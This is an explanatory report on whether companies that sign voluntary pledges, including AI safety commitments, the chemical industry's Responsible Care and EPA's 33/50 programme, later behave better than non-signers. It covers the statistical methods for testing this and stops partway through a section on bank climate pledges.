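# Do signers of voluntary tech pledges later behave differently from non-signers?

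## What would show that signing a pledge changed a company's behaviour?

A voluntary pledge is a public promise about future conduct that no law requires a company to make. Technology companies have signed pledges on human rights, privacy, carbon emissions, elections and, more recently, the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Other names for them include commitments, accords, codes, seals and membership principles. Environmental agencies were early users of voluntary programmes. In *Motivating Without Mandates*, Coglianese and Nash (2016) count perhaps 200 such programmes in the United States and more than 300 in the European Union. Much of what researchers know about testing a pledge comes from studying those programmes.

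Saying that a pledge "worked" can mean that the signer kept its promise, that signers behaved better than comparable companies that could have joined but did not, or that signing made them behave better. A company can keep every promise and still behave no better than a rival that never signed. If it does behave better, the reason may be that it was already the more careful company. The causal effect of signing is the difference between what a signer did and what the same company would have done had it not signed. Researchers cannot observe what it would have done, so they have to estimate it.

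Assessments of AI pledges usually measure only whether signers kept their promises. They usually produce a compliance score, the share of a pledge's promises for which an assessor finds evidence that the signer kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the signers of the 2023 White House AI commitments this way, on 30 yes-or-no indicators. It scored only signers, so it had no comparison group. It also used only what the companies had published, and a zero means that the search didn't find sufficient evidence. A company that protected its models well but published nothing about it therefore gets the same zero as a company that did nothing, and only one of the eight commitments required signers to publish anything. Wang and colleagues ask that future pledges come with transparency reports, partly to show whether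 companies did anything they would not have done anyway.

How much a finding can prove depends on its baseline. Harrison distinguishes three in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*. The simplest is a reference year, which is easy to abuse. In Canada's ARET programme, a challenge to industry to cut toxic discharges, each plant could pick its own starting year from 1988 onwards. Participants reported a 67% cut by the end of 1998, but roughly half of it had happened before the programme began. A more demanding baseline is "business as usual", an estimate of what would have happened without the programme. The hardest is what some other policy, such as regulation, would have achieved. A legislature needs this baseline to weigh a pledge against a law.

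### Kinds of pledge

Technology pledges fall roughly into four kinds, based on what an outsider can measure and who does the measuring, though some belong to more than one. This grouping is more useful for judging evidence than the one scholars of environmental policy usually use, which sorts pledges by whether a government wrote them, an industry wrote them on its own, or a government and companies negotiated them.

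Some pledges are promises made to a government. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twenty companies signed up to eight safety commitments, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Such pledges carry political weight, but often they are loosely worded and nobody checks compliance. AI laboratories also revise their commitments unilaterally, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a review of AI governance arrangements, so a company that signed a pledge one year may be committed to something different two years later.

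Other companies join a membership body that sets principles and then assesses its members. The value of the assessment depends heavily on who does it. In third-party verification, the assessor is independent of the company and has access to more than its public statements. Companies that adopt ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, can have a registered outside party certify their management system, whereas members of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, graded themselves for years. Even an outside audit may be narrow. Harrison describes Canadian audits that checked whether a plant had all the parts of a management system in place, but not what it emitted.

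With a self-certified seal, a company declares that it meets a set of criteria and displays a mark to show it. Energy Star, the American energy-efficiency label, worked largely like this until about 2010, when the agencies in charge tightened certification after critical reports from government auditors.

Numerical targets are the easiest to check, provided somebody collects the numbers. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme was named after its goals of cutting releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. However, those goals applied to the programme as a whole, and a company could join by writing in to promise a reduction of any size. Evaluators also cannot count on finding data. Of 137 voluntary agreements that the European Commission examined in 1997, 118 did not require companies to report their monitoring results, and 47 did not require any monitoring.

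### Why companies sign

A company's motive for signing affects how it would have behaved without the pledge, so motives bear directly on the evidence.

The desire to avoid regulation is the best documented of these motives. In a European Commission survey that Harrison cites, about two thirds of industry respondents named the chance to avoid or postpone regulation as the most important benefit of voluntary environmental agreements. A company with this motive may change its conduct, but it does so because of the threat of a law, and competitors that did not sign face the same threat.

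Companies in the same industry also share a reputation. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, notes that after the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, the shares of other chemical companies fell too. Outsiders could not tell careful producers from careless ones, so they punished the whole industry. Lenox calls this shared reputation a "reputation commons". Every company gains when the industry's reputation improves, whether or not it helped, so each is tempted to let others do the work. Large, well-known companies have the most to lose and are the most likely to join a pledge anyway.

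A pledge can also serve as a signal to customers and investors, who cannot inspect a company's practices but can see whether it has joined. Coglianese and Nash report that participants in environmental programmes spend more on advertising and place more value on customers' goodwill. They add that some managers join because they see their company as a leader and joining fits that image, a motive economists tend to leave out.

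Signing a pledge is informative only if poor performers would find it hard to do. If joining is easy and nobody checks compliance, they can use the pledge as cover. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe a "smoke screen" behind which all members look alike. They add that membership is a kind of insurance, because after an accident a company can show that it was following accepted practice. They distinguish adverse selection, where worse performers are more likely to sign because they gain most from the pledge's good name, from symbolic adoption, where a company takes on the outward form of the pledge without changing the practice it concerns. They allow that symbolic adoption may come from naivety rather than deceit.

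Lenox sorts companies by whether they join a pledge and whether they do the work it calls for. Leaders join and do the work, laggards join but don't do it, loners do it without joining, and free riders do neither. Any comparison of signers with non-signers therefore compares a mix of leaders and laggards with a mix of loners and free riders. The gap between the groups depends on the proportions in each mix as well as on any effect the pledge had.

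### What to measure

Studies of pledges look at four outcomes, and each can mislead.

**Conduct** is what a company does, such as how it answers a government's demand for user data or tests a model before release. People care about this outcome most, but outsiders see little of it. Companies' own accounts are a weak substitute. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) cite earlier research that found a strategic bias in what American companies chose to report about their greenhouse gas reductions. Their own study of the 33/50 programme used toxic-release figures that the law required factories to file. Most technology pledges cover conduct for which no comparable mandatory reporting exists. Data on non-signers are scarcer still. Coglianese complains in *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* that the Environmental Protection Agency never collected emissions figures for non-members of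 its flagship programme, Performance Track, and so could not support its statements about what the programme had changed.

Disclosure, meaning what a company publishes about its conduct, is much easier to count, but it is often what the pledge itself promises. The Seoul signers undertook to publish safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks a developer tests its models for and what it will do if a model reaches a danger threshold. If signers publish more frameworks than other developers, that would show they kept a promise to publish, not that their models are safer. Fuller reporting can also make a company look worse. King and Lenox raise the possibility that members of the chemical programme looked dirtier than outsiders partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

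Incidents such as accidents, data breaches and harmful outputs are closer to what a pledge is meant to prevent. But they are rare, so King and Lenox judged that accidents provide little information about a company's performance. When incidents are common enough to count, they rise with a company's size and exposure. A service with a billion users will have more incidents than an equally careful start-up with ten thousand, and journalists will report a larger share of them. Dividing the number of incidents by users or sales helps, as long as the divisor tracks exposure.

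An **enforcement action** is a formal step by a regulator, prosecutor or attorney general against a company, such as a complaint, a fine or a lawsuit. It requires both an offence and an official who is looking, and officials look hardest at large companies. Joining a voluntary programme can also change how hard they look. Coglianese and Nash report that companies that joined 33/50 later faced fewer inspections and enforcement actions, although the programme had never promised leniency. Mexico's Clean Industry programme did promise it. Certified plants were free from inspection for two years, so a clean enforcement record from that period is no evidence of good conduct. After the two years, members were as likely as non-members to be fined.

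### Selection effects

A selection effect is a difference between signers and non-signers that existed before signing and influenced who signed. Researchers who study voluntary programmes treat selection effects as the central obstacle to evaluating them. *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs*, from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, calls self-selection a major difficulty in evaluating any such programme. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih write in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US* that the decision to take part may not be random and may be correlated with the outcome being studied.

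Comparing signers with non-signers can overstate or understate a pledge's effect. Harrison recounts a 1980s argument about this problem in energy conservation schemes. One side held that evaluations overstated the benefits, because the people and firms that joined were those that could save energy most cheaply, and many would have done so anyway. The other side replied that joiners were those with the most to gain from the scheme and would have done less than non-participants without it, so comparing the two groups understated its effect. Harrison thinks understatement is the greater worry where a programme pays subsidies. Most technology pledges offer only recognition, and Harrison thinks overstatement is the greater worry for programmes of that kind, because companies that have already paid for the changes can get credit for them at no further cost.

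Adverse selection complicates this. If poor performers are more likely to sign a pledge, signers will look worse than non-signers at any given time. But they may also improve faster, because they have not yet made the easier improvements, or because they joined after an unusually bad year and then returned to normal. Selection can therefore make a pledge look harmful when a study compares companies' performance at one point in time, but helpful when it compares how much they improved.

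### Three ways to deal with selection, and a test for chance

**Matching** compares each signer with non-signers that resemble it in traits such as size, line of business and past record. This assumes that companies alike on those traits would have behaved alike without the pledge. The assumption can fail if something unlisted, such as a chief executive's convictions, drove both the signing and the conduct. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) warn in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that the traits must date from before the signing, because the pledge may have altered later ones. They also warn that matching on past results can mislead. Suppose non-signers normally have twice as many incidents as signers. The non-signers that match will then be those that have just had an unusually good year. The following year, their incidents rise back to the usual level, and the pledge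 appears to have protected the signers.

**Difference-in-differences** compares the change over time among signers with the change among non-signers:

$$\text{effect} = (\bar{Y}_{\text{signers, after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{signers, before}}) - (\bar{Y}_{\text{non-signers, after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{non-signers, before}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is a group's average outcome. Signers can be better or worse than non-signers from the start, because a constant gap cancels out in the subtraction. The method does assume "parallel trends", meaning that without the pledge, the two groups would have changed by the same amount. It also assumes no anticipation. If a company improves its behaviour in the months before signing, its "before" figure already includes that improvement, and the estimate will miss that part of the effect.

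Researchers usually check whether signers and non-signers followed parallel trends before the signing, but this doesn't show that the trends would have stayed parallel without the pledge. In an example that Roth and colleagues take from an earlier paper, boys and girls grow at much the same pace until about thirteen and then diverge, but bar mitzvahs don't cause the divergence. The check can also miss differences in trend when data are noisy. In a simple case, if the trends differ steadily by an amount the check would detect only half the time, researchers will also find a spurious "significant" effect half the time, rather than the intended 5%. Roth and colleagues recommend reporting how large a departure from parallel trends would overturn the result, relative to the largest departure seen before the signing.

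**Instrumental variables** rely on an outside factor, called an instrument, that leads some companies to sign and others not to, for reasons unrelated to their conduct. *Logs with zeros?* (2022), a paper on measuring percentage effects, reanalyses a field experiment in Nairobi that offered people an efficient stove at randomly chosen prices. The key assumption is that the price affected charcoal use only by influencing who bought a stove. Among people whose decision depended on the price, buying the stove cut average charcoal spending by 42%. A government that invited a random half of eligible companies to sign a pledge would create an equally good instrument. In practice, governments invite companies because they are large, risky or friendly, and those traits directly affect conduct. Even a valid instrument gives the effect only for companies that signed because of it, and these may differ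 from the enthusiasts that would have signed anyway.

**Permutation tests** check whether a gap between signers and non-signers could be due to chance. The researcher shuffles the labels "signer" and "non-signer" among the companies many times, recalculating the gap each time. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test works with few companies and doesn't require the data to follow a bell curve, but it assumes that signing was as good as random, so it cannot remove a selection effect. Roth and colleagues suggest using it as a benchmark: if chance could easily explain the gap even if a lottery had decided which companies signed, the data are not strong evidence of an effect without further assumptions.

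### An invented example

The table below uses made-up figures for a group of companies that signs a safety pledge and a similar number of companies that does not. It gives each group's total incidents in the year before the pledge and in a later year.

| Invented figures | Before | After | Change | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | 20 | 14 | −6 | −30% |
| Non-signers | 40 | 28 | −12 | −30% |

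Neither the gap between signers and non-signers nor the fall in signers' incidents shows that signing changed behaviour. Signers have half as many incidents as non-signers, but they also had half as many before anyone signed. Signers' incidents fell by 30% after signing, but non-signers' incidents fell by the same percentage.

The difference-in-differences estimate is the change among signers minus the change among non-signers, or (14 − 20) − (28 − 40) = +6. Taken at face value, this means the pledge caused six additional incidents a year. The estimate assumes that, without the pledge, signers would have had twelve fewer incidents, as non-signers did, and ended at eight. That assumption looks odd for groups that started so far apart, because it would predict minus two incidents if signers had started at ten.

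The alternative is to assume that both groups would have changed by the same percentage. *Logs with zeros?* calls this a "ratio" version of parallel trends and argues that it is often more reasonable when groups start at different levels, because an outside force is unlikely to add or subtract the same amount in both. Non-signers ended at 70% of their earlier figure. Applying 70% to the signers' 20 gives 14, which is their actual later figure, so under this assumption the pledge had no proportional effect.

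The same four numbers can therefore be reported as "half as many incidents", "six more incidents" or "no effect". *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) sets out the conditions under which the choice of scale does not matter. Broadly, either signing must be as good as random, or outcomes without the pledge must be stable over time, or the companies must be a mix of one group that meets the first condition and another that meets the second. Companies that choose whether to sign in a fast-changing industry do not meet any of these conditions, so a study of pledges has to justify its choice of scale. For incidents, the proportional scale is usually easier to defend, because a better security tool that spreads through an industry will prevent a similar share of each company's incidents, and companies with more incidents will see a larger drop in number.

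Working in percentages creates its own problem, because many companies have no incidents in a given year and zero has no logarithm. A common fix is to add one before taking logs, but *Logs with zeros?* shows that the answer then depends on the units. In a study of bribes at the border between Mozambique and South Africa, the estimated effect of a tariff cut was −3.7 when bribes were measured in Mozambican meticais and −0.11 when they were measured in thousands of dollars. Comparing group averages, as in the table, avoids the problem.

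### Spillovers, pledges that everyone signs, and a dozen companies

All the comparisons so far assume that the pledge did not affect non-signers. A spillover is a change that the pledge causes in non-signers' conduct. Safety techniques may spread from signers to non-signers, or campaigners may target companies that did not sign. Zhou, Bi and Segerson (2020) separate the effect of taking part in a programme from the effect of the programme's existence, and show that standard methods give inaccurate estimates of a programme's effect when there are spillovers. In the invented example, suppose that neither group would have improved without the pledge. The pledge then prevented 18 incidents a year, six among signers and twelve among non-signers, but the proportional comparison still gives an effect of zero.

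Researchers disagree about how often pledges change the behaviour of non-signers. Coglianese and Nash regard such spillovers from environmental programmes as weak at best. King and Lenox offer a spillover as one possible explanation for their finding that chemical companies outside Responsible Care improved faster after its launch. The figures would look the same whether a pledge led everyone to improve or everyone improved for other reasons. Telling these apart requires a comparison group that the pledge could not have reached, such as a similar industry or another country. Spillovers can also make a pledge look more effective than it is. Non-signers may cut back on costly safety work to undercut signers' prices, which would make signers look better by comparison even if they hadn't changed.

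When nearly every important company signs a pledge, few non-signers are left for comparison. The Seoul signers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, along with the Chinese developers Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. Developers that haven't signed such a pledge are likely to be smaller, newer or subject to different governments, and any of those differences could explain a gap in conduct. Researchers can instead compare early signers with companies that signed later, using only the period before the later group joined. This works if the timing was more or less accidental, which it probably was not among the White House signers. The first group averaged 69.0% on the compliance score, while the second, which signed two months later, averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

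Finally, a pledge may cover too few companies for standard margins of error to be reliable. The chemical industry has thousands of plants with yearly emissions figures, but a pledge on advanced AI may concern only a dozen or so companies. Standard margins of error rely on averaging over many independent units, and with a handful of signers, one scandal or change of chief executive can move the group's average. Statisticians have devised corrections, but according to Roth and colleagues, all of them require potentially strong extra assumptions, commonly that companies are alike in some respect. A finding of "no significant difference" among twelve companies is weak evidence that the pledge did nothing, because a study that small would detect only a very large effect.

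If fifteen companies sign a pledge and one does not, a permutation test cannot show a difference at the customary 5% threshold, however bad the non-signer's record is. There are only sixteen ways to assign the labels, so the probability that the non-signer would have the worst record by chance is one in sixteen, or about 6%. With six signers and six non-signers there are 924 ways, so a large enough difference can meet the threshold.

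## What did the chemical industry's pledge and similar environmental programmes show?

Since 1987, American factories have had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) how much they release of more than two hundred toxic chemicals. The rule covers any plant with ten or more employees that makes or processes 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or uses 10,000. The resulting Toxic Release Inventory covers more than 95% of the chemical industry's output. Companies calculate the figures themselves, so the data contain errors, but they cover individual plants of both signers and non-signers and start before the main pledges did. King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Their remark applies to most of the technology industry.

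### Responsible Care

In the years around the Bhopal disaster, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a programme its members ratified in October 1989. Every member had to adopt it, so a "signer" in these studies is a member of the trade association, and many members had joined years earlier for the lobbying.

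The pledge consisted of ten principles and six codes, which covered emergency planning, pollution prevention, process safety, employees' health, distribution and customers' handling of products. Together the codes listed over 100 management practices for companies to adopt, but did not specify what results companies had to achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing" reductions without stating their size, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices.

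Members graded their own progress each year, and each company's chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but when King and Lenox studied it, it had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements, partly because competition law limits how far rivals may punish each other. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The nuclear industry's equivalent body went further and twice passed its own assessment of a member to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

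*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes two tests of the pledge by campaigners. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that the programme obliged them to make public. About one plant in ten answered all nine questions (17% of the 58% that responded). When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of plants were willing and able to give the information.

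### Members' emissions

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, but they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then scored each plant on the gap between its actual emissions and their estimate of what a plant of its size and line of business would normally emit that year. Members were larger than non-members, more specialised in chemicals and better known, judging by which names business students recognised. Members also polluted more than expected for their size and sector, which is direct evidence of adverse selection.

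They then asked whether members' scores improved faster, using the model

$$\text{improvement} = \beta' x + \delta \cdot \text{member} + \varepsilon$$

where $x$ stands for size, past emissions and the other traits, and $\delta$ is the difference that goes with membership. The estimate of $\delta$ was −0.045, so members improved more slowly. The gap was statistically significant but small, since yearly changes in the score had a standard deviation of about 0.4. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the estimate stayed negative but was no longer significant. That version depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it had little chance of detecting anything.

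A before-and-after comparison gives firmer evidence. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by about two. This difference remained significant when each company served as its own control. King and Lenox are more confident that the pledge did not speed up members' improvement than that the pledge slowed it. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could have cited a large, real improvement that had little to do with its pledge.

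Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, returned to the question with data up to 2001 on 2,735 plants. They distrusted one of King and Lenox's inputs, a ratio showing how a plant's output has changed, because plants reported it inconsistently. A plant whose output fell by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. They measured toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. Between 1990 and 2000, this fell by an average of 11.8% a year among Responsible Care members and 2.6% a year among non-members. These raw averages don't adjust for differences between the two groups. Members' plants had about three times as much pollution per employee over the whole period, and they differed in size, ownership and line of business.

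To deal with self-selection, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the fact that a company decides whether to join for all its plants at once. Suppose that local politics force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, and if it joins for that reason, its Louisiana plant is counted as a member's plant because of events unrelated to Louisiana. Traits of a company's other plants can therefore serve as instruments for membership, provided that know-how gained at one plant doesn't make it cheaper to clean up the next. For companies with a single plant, the instruments were whether the company had belonged to the association before 1989, whether it was a member the year before, and how common membership was in its line of business. These are less convincing, because whatever made a company join in the past may also affect how it runs its plant now.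 Statistical checks did not reject either set of instruments, but such checks cannot prove that an instrument is valid.

In the main results, members' pollution per employee was slightly higher than that of equivalent non-members, but the difference was not significant. The margin of error ran from 2% lower to 12% higher, which rules out a substantial benefit. When Gamper-Rabindran and Finger let the effect vary over time, members polluted 7% to 9% more in some periods. That difference is larger than the average yearly fall of 6% across all plants, but the estimates are significant only at the looser 10% level. Li and colleagues cite the version of the study later published in 2013 as evidence that joining made members' environmental performance worse. Taken together, both teams' work provides stronger evidence that the pledge did not reduce members' emissions than that it increased them.

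### Members' accidents

The same two economists reached the opposite conclusion about accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year between 1988 and 2001, a cut of 69.3%. They counted accidents that killed someone or sent at least three people to hospital, which employers had to report by law.

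Their instrument was the share of a company's toxic releases that fell under strict federal rules on hazardous air pollutants. A company with a high share had to install pollution controls anyway, so a pledge to cut pollution cost it little extra. In their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that these controls do not directly affect accidents, because capturing fumes before they leave a plant does not stop a worker falling or a vessel bursting.

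The slides also give the underlying accident rates, which show how much of the result comes from the model.

| Accidents per 100 plants a year | Non-members, actual | Members, actual | Members, modelled without the pledge | Members, modelled with the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 1.12 | 1.59 | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Process accidents and those linked to breaches of the codes | 0.74 | 1.19 | 6.70 | 0.95 |
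| Fatal accidents | 0.41 | 0.57 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

Members had more accidents per plant than non-members. The 69% cut holds only if, without the pledge, their plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members' plants. The second row is even harder to accept, because the model predicts more process and code-related accidents (6.70) than serious accidents of all kinds (4.31), although the first group is a subset of the second. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated each row separately, and both effects are significant only at the 10% level, so the true figures could be far smaller. Matching has limits, but it gives a more believable estimate. When they matched members' plants with similar non-members' plants, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, which is a cut of a little under a third given members' actual rate.

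Before any statistical adjustment, members appear to have more serious accidents than non-members per plant but fewer per worker, because their plants are larger. In the pollution study, members' plants had 264 employees on average and non-members' had 102. Combining those averages with the accident rates above gives roughly 6 serious accidents per 100,000 workers a year for members and 11 for non-members. The American Chemistry Council uses the per-worker measure when it states that members' safety record in 2024 was almost three times better than that of the chemical business overall. That comparison does not account for which kinds of companies join.

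There are good reasons why a pledge might reduce accidents but not emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that an accident costs the company itself money, through liability and insurance, and that managers can prevent many accidents just by being attentive. Responsible Care drew managers' attention to accidents by having chief executives sign the yearly reports and by holding regional meetings where leading companies pressed the laggards. But cutting toxic releases often takes expensive new equipment and brings the company little in return, because the law did not restrict several of the chemicals.

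Any safety benefit may have been limited to the early years. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to 1995–2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. Either the effect had worn off or the rest of the industry had caught up.

From 2005 the association required members to obtain certification from an outside auditor. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 plants before and after the change and found no significant effect on accidents, though serious accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate improvement. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants, although an earlier version of their study had suggested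 a benefit.

### The 33/50 programme

The EPA's 33/50 programme is a cleaner test in one respect, because joining it did not mean joining a lobby. In early 1991 the agency wrote to the 509 companies that released most of the 17 target chemicals, and in July it wrote to 4,534 more. By 1995 it had invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 had accepted. Members faced no penalty for missing their targets or dropping out.

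The agency announced that releases had reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. But it counted from 1988, three years before it sent the first invitation. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) reports that members' releases fell by 59.3% between 1990 and 1996, against 42.9% for non-members. Factories' releases of toxic chemicals that the programme did not cover fell by 25.3%. Some of the decline in the target chemicals would have happened anyway, because an international treaty was phasing out two of them to protect the ozone layer.

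Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies and allowed for the fact that members had chosen to join. They concluded that the programme led to significant cuts, which Innes and Sam put at just under 19% of releases. But their analysis did not separate the programme from the passage of time. Emissions were falling across industry, and the programme's years were also the later years, so some of the general decline could pass for an effect of joining. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, examined companies from 19 industry groups and attributed the fall between 1991 and 1995 to an independent trend. (Their Khanna is Neha Khanna, whereas Khanna and Damon's is Madhu Khanna.)

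Innes and Sam re-examined the question using data on 319 manufacturers. They allowed for year-by-year changes and still estimated that the programme cut members' emissions by over 45% from their earlier level, mostly in the first year. That estimate is probably too high, because their model measures emissions in toxicity-weighted pounds, not percentages, and the average member emitted nearly eight times as much as the average non-member. If every company had cut emissions by the same percentage, part of the members' larger drop in pounds would still have been counted as an effect of joining. In percentage terms, members' releases fell by about 50% between 1991 and 1995 and non-members' by about 34%, a gap of 16.5 points.

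Even that gap may not be due to the programme, because the two groups were already cutting their releases at different rates. Between 1988 and 1990, before the programme began, the companies that later joined cut their releases by 18.5%, compared with 35.5% for the others. Members also had more of the easy reductions left to make.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, compared plants that had made their own commitment to the programme with sister plants under the same parent company that had not. Among 2,034 plants of 197 member companies, those that committed did not cut their emissions more than the others. Comparing plants within a company removes many differences between companies, but it would also miss any effect that the parent's promise had on all its plants. Vidovic and Khanna cite another plant-level study, by Bi and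 Khanna, that included plants of companies outside the programme and found a significant reduction.

The evidence is therefore consistent with anything from no effect to a cut of about a fifth. A 2007 review in Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, covered 33/50 and several other programmes and found no truly convincing evidence of dramatic improvement. It advised against voluntary programmes where the aim is a major change in behaviour.

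### Inspections and enforcement

Innes and Sam also estimate that by 1995 joining 33/50 had reduced regulators' inspections of a plant by 37%, or by 26% in a different model, and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44%. Companies with a recent enforcement action against them were more likely to join, which fits the idea that they were seeking leniency.

The raw figures show a smaller difference. In the three years to 1991, members' plants faced an enforcement action in 5.2% of plant-years and non-members' plants in 6.1%. Both rates then rose, to 7.5% and 10.6%, as enforcement increased generally. The difference between those two increases could be due to chance, and Innes and Sam get the 44% figure only after adjusting for size, location, past violations and other factors.

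Responsible Care brought a similar benefit. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned workplace-safety inspections, the only kind that a plant's current performance does not trigger. However, members' overall chance of an inspection was no lower.

### How far to trust the pooled result

In 2008 Darnall and Sides combined nine studies of voluntary environmental programmes, published between 1999 and 2007, and found that non-participants did 7.7% better than participants. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), a trade-press report on their work, quotes Darnall's explanation that some participants take the credit without pursuing the goals, and some non-participants set themselves stricter goals than the programmes do.

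The 7.7% figure is hard to interpret because the nine studies measured different things. Darnall and Sides counted as performance any objective change in pollution or in something that contributes to it, including recycling and time spent out of compliance with the law, so the average does not describe any one of these outcomes. Pooling does not remove selection effects either. If dirtier companies tend to join, studies that fail to correct for this will be wrong in the same direction, and averaging them makes the wrong estimate look more precise. The pooled studies also predate the work on accidents, which is the most favourable evidence for Responsible Care. The figure is a reason to doubt that participants in these programmes generally did much better than others, but it does not establish that joining makes a company 7.7% worse.

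### What carries over to technology companies

The difference between the accident and emissions results suggests that a pledge is more likely to change conduct when failure would hurt the company itself, and this is the most useful lesson for technology pledges. By analogy, a promise to protect customers' passwords or the company's own trade secrets is more likely to work than a promise to limit harm to people who are not its customers. No study of the chemical industry tested this directly, and the accident result is uncertain.

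Reputation probably works in a similar way in the chemical and technology industries. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major crisis in the industry, and less once Responsible Care existed. The pledge could therefore benefit its members even though their emissions fell no faster. The American Chemistry Council still presents it as a substitute for some regulation. In 2024, one of its officials described it as "eliminating the need for unnecessary and duplicative regulatory burden". A technology company could also sign a pledge to protect its reputation or avoid regulation, and neither reason requires it to change what it does.

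The size of these effects does not carry over to technology pledges. Chemical companies were already bound by law, including workplace inspections and air-pollution rules, when they made their promises, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude that self-regulation is best treated as a complement to such law. Many technology pledges cover conduct that no regulator inspects. A chemical plant also often needs new equipment to cut its emissions, whereas an online service can change a policy for all its users in a day and reverse it just as fast. Yearly figures, which suit a factory, could miss both changes.

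The methods are also hard to apply to AI developers. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could use a company's other plants to explain why it joined, because each plant had its own neighbours, local rules and emissions record. An AI developer typically makes one set of decisions for the whole company, so researchers have no equivalent of those plants to use.

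## Do companies and banks with climate pledges cut emissions more than others?

A bank makes thousands of separate loan decisions, and many companies borrow from more than one bank. Researchers can therefore compare how signers and non-signers of a climate pledge treated the same borrower in the same year, a comparison that AI pledges do not allow.

A bank's climate pledge mainly concerns its "financed emissions", the greenhouse gases released by the companies it lends to. The bank can reduce them by lending less to heavy polluters (divestment) or by pressing its borrowers to pollute less (engagement).

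### European banks with net-zero commitments

The largest pledge of this kind was the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, launched in 2021 with United Nations backing. Members promised to bring their lending and investments into line with net-zero emissions by 2050, meaning that the economy would release no more greenhouse gas than it removed. Each bank agreed to set 2030 targets within 18 months for the sectors where it could make the most difference, have an outside party validate them within four years, and report its progress. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) describes the alliance as one of the strictest climate initiatives for banks, and possibly the strictest. A bank that failed to report could lose its membership, but it was unclear whether one that missed its targets faced any penalty.

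Sastry and colleagues used the European Central Bank's credit register, which covers nearly all bank lending to companies within the euro area. Of the 331 banking groups in the register, 34 had joined the alliance. Members tended to be much larger, with average assets of €446 billion, against about €30 billion for the rest. In 2018, before the alliance existed, the future members had a larger share of their worldwide lending in mining, which includes coal, oil and gas (1.39% against 0.47%), and a smaller share of their euro-area lending in activities that the European Union classes as sustainable (16.3% against 22.9%). A simple comparison of portfolios would therefore have made signers look worse, regardless of the pledge's effect.

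To get round this, they extended the difference-in-differences method by a further step. They asked whether signers' lending to the sectors they had targeted changed relative to their other lending, and relative to what non-signers did. The model is

$$\log(\text{loan}_{bft}) = \alpha_{bf} + \delta_{ft} + \gamma_{bt} + \beta\,(\text{joined}_{bt} \times \text{targeted}_{bf}) + \varepsilon_{bft}$$

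for bank $b$, borrower $f$ and year $t$. The first term, $\alpha$, absorbs any lasting relationship between a bank and a borrower. The second, $\delta$, absorbs changes in how much the borrower wanted to borrow that year, and $\gamma$ absorbs the bank's overall growth. What remains, $\beta$, is the extra change in lending to targeted sectors once a bank had joined. Only borrowers with at least two lenders can contribute to the estimate.

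The table gives the main results as percentages. The range covers the effects that are compatible with the data at 95% confidence.

| Outcome after the bank joined | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lending to targeted sectors | +1.2% | −2.7% to +5.2% |
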